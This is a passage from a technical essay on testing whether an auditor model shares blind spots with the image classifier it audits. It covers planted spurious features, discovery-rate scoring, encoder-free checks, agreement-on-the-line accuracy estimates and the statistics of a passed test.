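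A mixed panel avoids some of the shared errors, whatever their cause. Adding five open-weight judges to the six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges on the first dataset from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three judges from different companies did better still, at 93.3%, so the judges' accuracy can matter more than their independence in a vote.

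Liu proposes a way to separate difficulty from shared misconceptions. Each problem gives every model the same chance p of being right, which varies from problem to problem. A model that is wrong gives one particular popular wrong answer with probability s, and some other wrong answer otherwise. The chance that all M models agree on the popular wrong answer is

s^M · E[(1 − p)^M].

The first factor measures how often the models' mistakes coincide when they all fail, and the second measures how often they all fail on hard problems. A panel of four models never all gave the same wrong answer to the competition problems, but they did on 3.0% of graduate-level science questions and 14.3% of questions in a broad test of knowledge. In the science cases that Liu inspected, the models had all applied the same convention or rule of thumb, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit. When all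 four models agreed on an answer in the knowledge test, it was wrong about 30% of the time. The panel's accuracy on the science and knowledge tests was low for such capable models, at 37% and 46%, so the way Liu ran the tests may have contributed to the errors.

The formula also shows why the number of possible answers matters in an audit. If the only labels are "cow" and "camel", two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so s is 1 and the auditor never flags a failure it shares. If the auditor can name any animal, it might call a cow on a beach a horse while the target calls it a camel. Because they disagree, a person will look at the photograph.

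## How to test an auditor for blind spots it shares with its target

To compare two models' errors directly, a team needs correct labels, and even then the comparison doesn't show whether the auditor can find out why the target fails. A team can test this by giving a target a known fault and checking whether the auditor finds it. Researchers already test slice discovery tools in this way. With a few additions, the test also shows how much the auditor's encoder matters:

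1. List properties that could become spurious features, without using an encoder to choose them.
2. Plant each property in the training data at several strengths, so that it goes with one label.
3. Train a target on each version, confirm that it relies on the property, and train a clean target for comparison.
4. Run the auditor on every target and record how often it finds the property.
5. Repeat with an auditor on a different encoder, and with checks that use no pretrained encoder.

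### Choosing the properties

If the team used CLIP to list how its photographs differ, the list would contain only properties that CLIP represents. A better source of properties to test is the history of the data, including the cameras, file formats, websites and hospitals involved. The 12 processing and camera properties that Ramos and colleagues tested are good examples. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background.

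To draw a statistical conclusion, the team has to define a set of features in advance and choose from it at random. Ten kinds of mark in five positions and four sizes, for example, would give a set of 200 features.

### Planting a feature and confirming that the target uses it

Suppose the team adds a watermark to 90% of the camel photographs and 10% of the cow photographs in the training data, but to half of each in the test data. A target that relies on the watermark will then make errors on the watermarked cows in the test data, which the auditor can try to find. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses the same design for skin photographs and chest X-rays.

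The strength of a planted feature can mean how visible it is or how often it appears with the label. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) varied the frequency by adding a coloured square to different shares of the dog photographs in CIFAR-10. As the share rose, the network became worse at recognising ships with the square and dogs without it.

Targets don't always learn the planted feature. To check, Adebayo and colleagues calculate a spurious score,

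Pr[ f(T(x)) = j | f(x) ≠ j ],

where f is the target, T adds the feature and j is the label it goes with. This is the share of photographs that switch to label j when the feature appears. They counted a model as relying on a feature if it scored above 0.85, and as clean if it scored below 0.1 for every feature and label. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) tried to plant faults in networks trained on COCO photographs, and the networks learned all the intended faults in only 65 of 90 cases. Without this check, a team could blame its auditor for missing a fault that doesn't exist.

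A target can't rely much on a feature that its frozen encoder barely represents, as with compression in DINOv2, so the auditor is right to report nothing. This also means planting a spurious feature can't test what happens when the shared encoder has lost the core feature.

To test for shared blind spots, the team can choose a task in which a known change to the photograph must change the answer. For example, if the task is to say whether a cow faces left or right, a target that gives the same answer for a photograph and its mirror image must be wrong about one of them. If an auditor built on the same encoder gives the same answers as the target, it would record the wrong answer as correct.

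### Deciding what counts as finding the feature

Plumb and colleagues define how to score tools that return groups of photographs. A returned group belongs to a planted fault if at least 80% of its images have that fault. The tool has found the fault if that fault's groups together contain at least 80% of the affected images. The discovery rate is the share of planted faults that the tool finds, and the false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that belong to no planted fault.

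PlaneSpot's developers trained networks to detect squares in simple drawings, and planted faults by mislabeling drawings with certain combinations of features, such as a square with a circle. They then ran a similar experiment with photographs, lowering both thresholds to 50%.

| Tool | Representation it uses | Discovery rate, drawings | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | The target's | 88% | 48% |
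| Spotlight | The target's | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | CLIP | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | A separate robust network | 43% | 9% |

Domino did worse than Spotlight on drawings but better on photographs. Plumb and colleagues attribute this partly to CLIP, whose training images probably resemble photographs more than drawings. A team should therefore test its auditor on the kind of images it will be used on. The tools also found a smaller share of the faults when a target had several, often because they merged different faults into one group. The team should therefore sometimes plant two or three features together.

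The person who runs the auditor shouldn't know what the team planted. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw only its predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. No explanation led participants to clearly reject the faulty classifiers if they hadn't been warned about possible spurious features. Among those who had been warned, only users of TCAV, which tests for a concept the user names, rejected them.

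The clean targets are used to catch false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps of the most influential pixels often highlighted the hospital tag even when the model didn't rely on it. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) found that explanations contain a significant amount of information about unknown spurious features. The participants may have been unable to extract it, so a team should test its auditor together with the people who will interpret the results.

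### Checks that use no pretrained encoder

The team can look for the planted feature in four other ways:

- **File metadata**, such as the format, file size and camera model.
- **Pixel statistics**, such as the average colour of each corner or the amount of fine detail.
- **Collection records**, such as the website or hospital each image came from.
- **Human labels** on a random sample of photographs.

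Some of these checks take minutes. According to *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), datasets for training detectors of AI-generated images commonly store real images as JPEG files and generated ones as PNG files, and this difference in encoding drives the scores of six published detectors. Counting file formats by label would expose the correlation. The team would still have to test its own target on the same images saved in both formats to find out whether it relies on the format.

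Each check can miss problems. Websites often remove metadata, and people can't see light compression. A random sample of 60 photographs has a 95% chance of including at least one from a group that makes up 5% of the collection, but a person who sees one watermark may not realise that it matters. Some pixel-level methods also find more shortcuts than others. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) searched for bands of fine or coarse detail that a classifier relies on, and found strong shortcuts for six of ten ImageNet categories, compared with two for an earlier method.

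### Interpreting the results

The table covers one planted feature at one strength, when the target relies on it.

| Auditor on the target's original encoder | Auditor on a different encoder | Check without an encoder | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds it | Finds it | Finds it | No blind spot for this feature |
| Misses it | Finds it | Either | The original encoder represents the feature too weakly for this auditor |
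| Finds it | Misses it | Either | The different encoder is a worse choice for this feature |
| Misses it | Misses it | Finds it | Both encoders represent it too weakly, or the auditing method can't use it |
| Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | The feature is too faint for all three checks |

If the auditor misses the watermark, the team can find out whether the encoder or the auditing method is responsible by training a probe on the auditor's encoder, using the team's record of which photographs have the watermark. If the probe detects the watermark, the auditing method is responsible. If it doesn't, the encoder probably lacks the information in a usable form.

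The same probe can identify a frozen auditor that misses information that a fine-tuned target uses. In that case, the probe fails on the original encoder but succeeds on the target's fine-tuned copy, so the team should also run the auditor on that copy.

Testing at several strengths matters because the target may rely on a feature that is too weak for the auditor to detect. Suppose the target starts relying on the watermark when the watermark appears on 60% of camel photographs, but the auditor first reports it at 90%. If the team tested only at 95%, the auditor would pass, even though it misses the fault between 60% and 90%.

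### Searching for inputs on which two encoders disagree

A team can plant only the features it thinks of. To find others, it can search for pairs of photographs that the auditor's encoder represents as similar but a second encoder does not, as researchers did to find CLIP-blind pairs. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) scores each input by how well its nearest neighbours under one encoder match its neighbours under several others. It then trains a small network to predict this score from the first encoder's representation alone, so screening new images takes little compute. But the network is limited by the first encoder, because it always gives the same score to two inputs which that encoder represents identically.

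The search finds only differences that the second encoder can detect. If neither encoder represents the watermark, two photographs that differ only in the watermark get the same encoding from both, and the search never returns them. Comparing raw pixels would reveal the difference, but it would also return many pairs whose differences don't matter.

### Estimating errors from disagreement

Disagreement between models can also help a team estimate how often a target fails on new, unlabelled data. The method, agreement-on-the-line, uses several models trained for the same task. For many changes in data, models' accuracy on familiar data predicts their accuracy on new data along a straight line:

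Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, which makes the relation straighter. When this holds, the rate at which pairs of models agree often follows a line with the same a and b. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so the team can fit the line to agreement and then use it to convert familiar accuracy into new accuracy. If a is 1 and b is −0.5, a model that is right on 90% of familiar photographs should be right on about 78% of the new ones.

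A shared encoder could make this estimate too high, because models fine-tuned from one base may make the same mistakes on new data and so keep agreeing with each other. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of making such models differ. They gave each model's head different random starting weights, showed each model the training data in a different order, or trained each model on a different 10% of the data. The table gives the average error of the estimate, as a percentage of the true score.

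| Source of variation | Heads on frozen CLIP, corrupted images | Fully fine-tuned language models, questions about Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting heads | 14.6% | 6.3% |
| Order of the data | 37.0% | 10.3% |
| Subset of the data | 35.9% | 16.2% |

Only random starting heads reliably produced enough disagreement. Models trained on different subsets of the data, or on the same data in a different order, agreed too much on new data. The source of variation mattered less when training changed the models more, and it made little difference for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. But it still mattered for fully fine-tuned CLIP, where the average error on corrupted images was 29.4% with random heads, 33.6% with subsets and 70.0% with reordering.

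Saxena and colleagues don't explain why the starting head matters, but the earlier example of the black corner suggests that a head's starting weights determine how it responds to features missing from the training data. Two heads would then respond to those features in the same way if they started from the same weights, and disagree if they didn't.

Models with the same frozen CLIP weights can disagree enough to reveal an overall drop in accuracy, which partly answers the worry about shared encoders. However, an accuracy estimate based on their disagreement doesn't identify which photographs the target gets wrong or which feature is responsible. If the encoder records only the ground, even heads that start from random weights will agree about a cow on a beach, so the estimate won't fall.

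Mixing encoders is not a simple remedy. Language models fine-tuned from different bases, including Llama, GPT and OPT, followed the same line, but earlier work found that different image encoders can follow different lines.

### Later tests of the estimate

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) used 29 datasets to test ten ways of predicting accuracy without labels. They scored how well each method ranked models by accuracy, from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one. Agreement-on-the-line did very well on artificial corruptions but poorly on several datasets with spurious features. For the first three of those datasets listed below, the test data were a group on which models usually do worst.

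| Test data | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.99 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.47 |
| Blond men in celebrity portraits | 0.16 |
| Ill women in chest X-rays | −0.53 |
| Tissue from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | −0.64 |

To check whether small groups caused the failures, Yu and colleagues tested single categories from another dataset, without a strong spurious correlation. The correlation they measured there was between 0.68 and 0.92, so they conclude that spurious correlations play a key role in the failures. Their models came from several encoders, unlike those in the experiment with random heads on one encoder.

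A poor fit to the agreement line gives some warning. Saxena and colleagues excluded data from their main comparison if R², which measures how closely the points follow the line, was 0.95 or less. Camelyon17 scored 0.59. But a good fit can hide a problem in part of the data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays and tested them on X-rays from another source. The models' accuracies on the two sources had a correlation of 0.86. Yet in a subset containing 77% of the new X-rays, the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on the familiar X-rays tended to do worse on these. The researchers had searched for such a subset, but they confirmed the result on models left out of the search, and random subsets kept the positive correlation.

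Label errors can have a similar effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that the relation can turn negative when training data contain both wrong labels and a spurious feature, and the models memorise the wrong labels.

A more basic limit is that agreement-on-the-line works best on data that reveal little about spurious features. The method depends on a strong positive correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which new data reveal a model's reliance on spurious features, and under those conditions this correlation should be absent.

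### What a passed test supports

Suppose the team draws 60 features at random from its defined set, and the auditor finds all of them. If the auditor's true miss rate on the set were m, it would pass with probability

(1 − m)⁶⁰.

If the miss rate m is 5%, the probability of no misses among 60 features is 4.6%, so a team that finds none can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 5%. With n features and no misses, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so a limit of 1% takes about 300 features. A single miss among 60 raises the limit to just under 8%.

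The 60 features must be separate random draws, so one watermark at 60 different strengths would count as one feature. The team also has to replace any feature that the target doesn't learn, so the result would apply only to features that such targets learn. At the success rate Plumb and colleagues had with photographs, the team would need about 83 attempts to get 60 usable targets.

The test provides no evidence about features outside the set. If the set contains only visible marks, for example, a perfect score doesn't show that the auditor can detect compression or a laboratory's stain. Natural faults may also differ from planted ones, a question Plumb and colleagues leave open. An auditor that reports every possible feature would find all 60, so the team has to publish the false alarms on clean targets along with the miss rate.

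### Why more neural auditors don't remove the need for a check

Adding auditors helps a team find more features only if the auditors miss different ones. If each of three auditors misses 20% of features and their misses are independent, the panel misses only 0.8%. But if every auditor shrinks its images to 224 pixels, and 5% of the features disappear at that size, the panel will miss at least 5%, however many auditors the team adds. The team can't detect this problem by checking whether the auditors agree.

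The team eventually needs a way to check the panel that doesn't depend on a network, because any network used as a check would have its own encoder to test. Planting features provides one, since the team knows which photographs it changed. For features that nobody planted, the team can open the original files, read the collection records and look at a random sample at full size.
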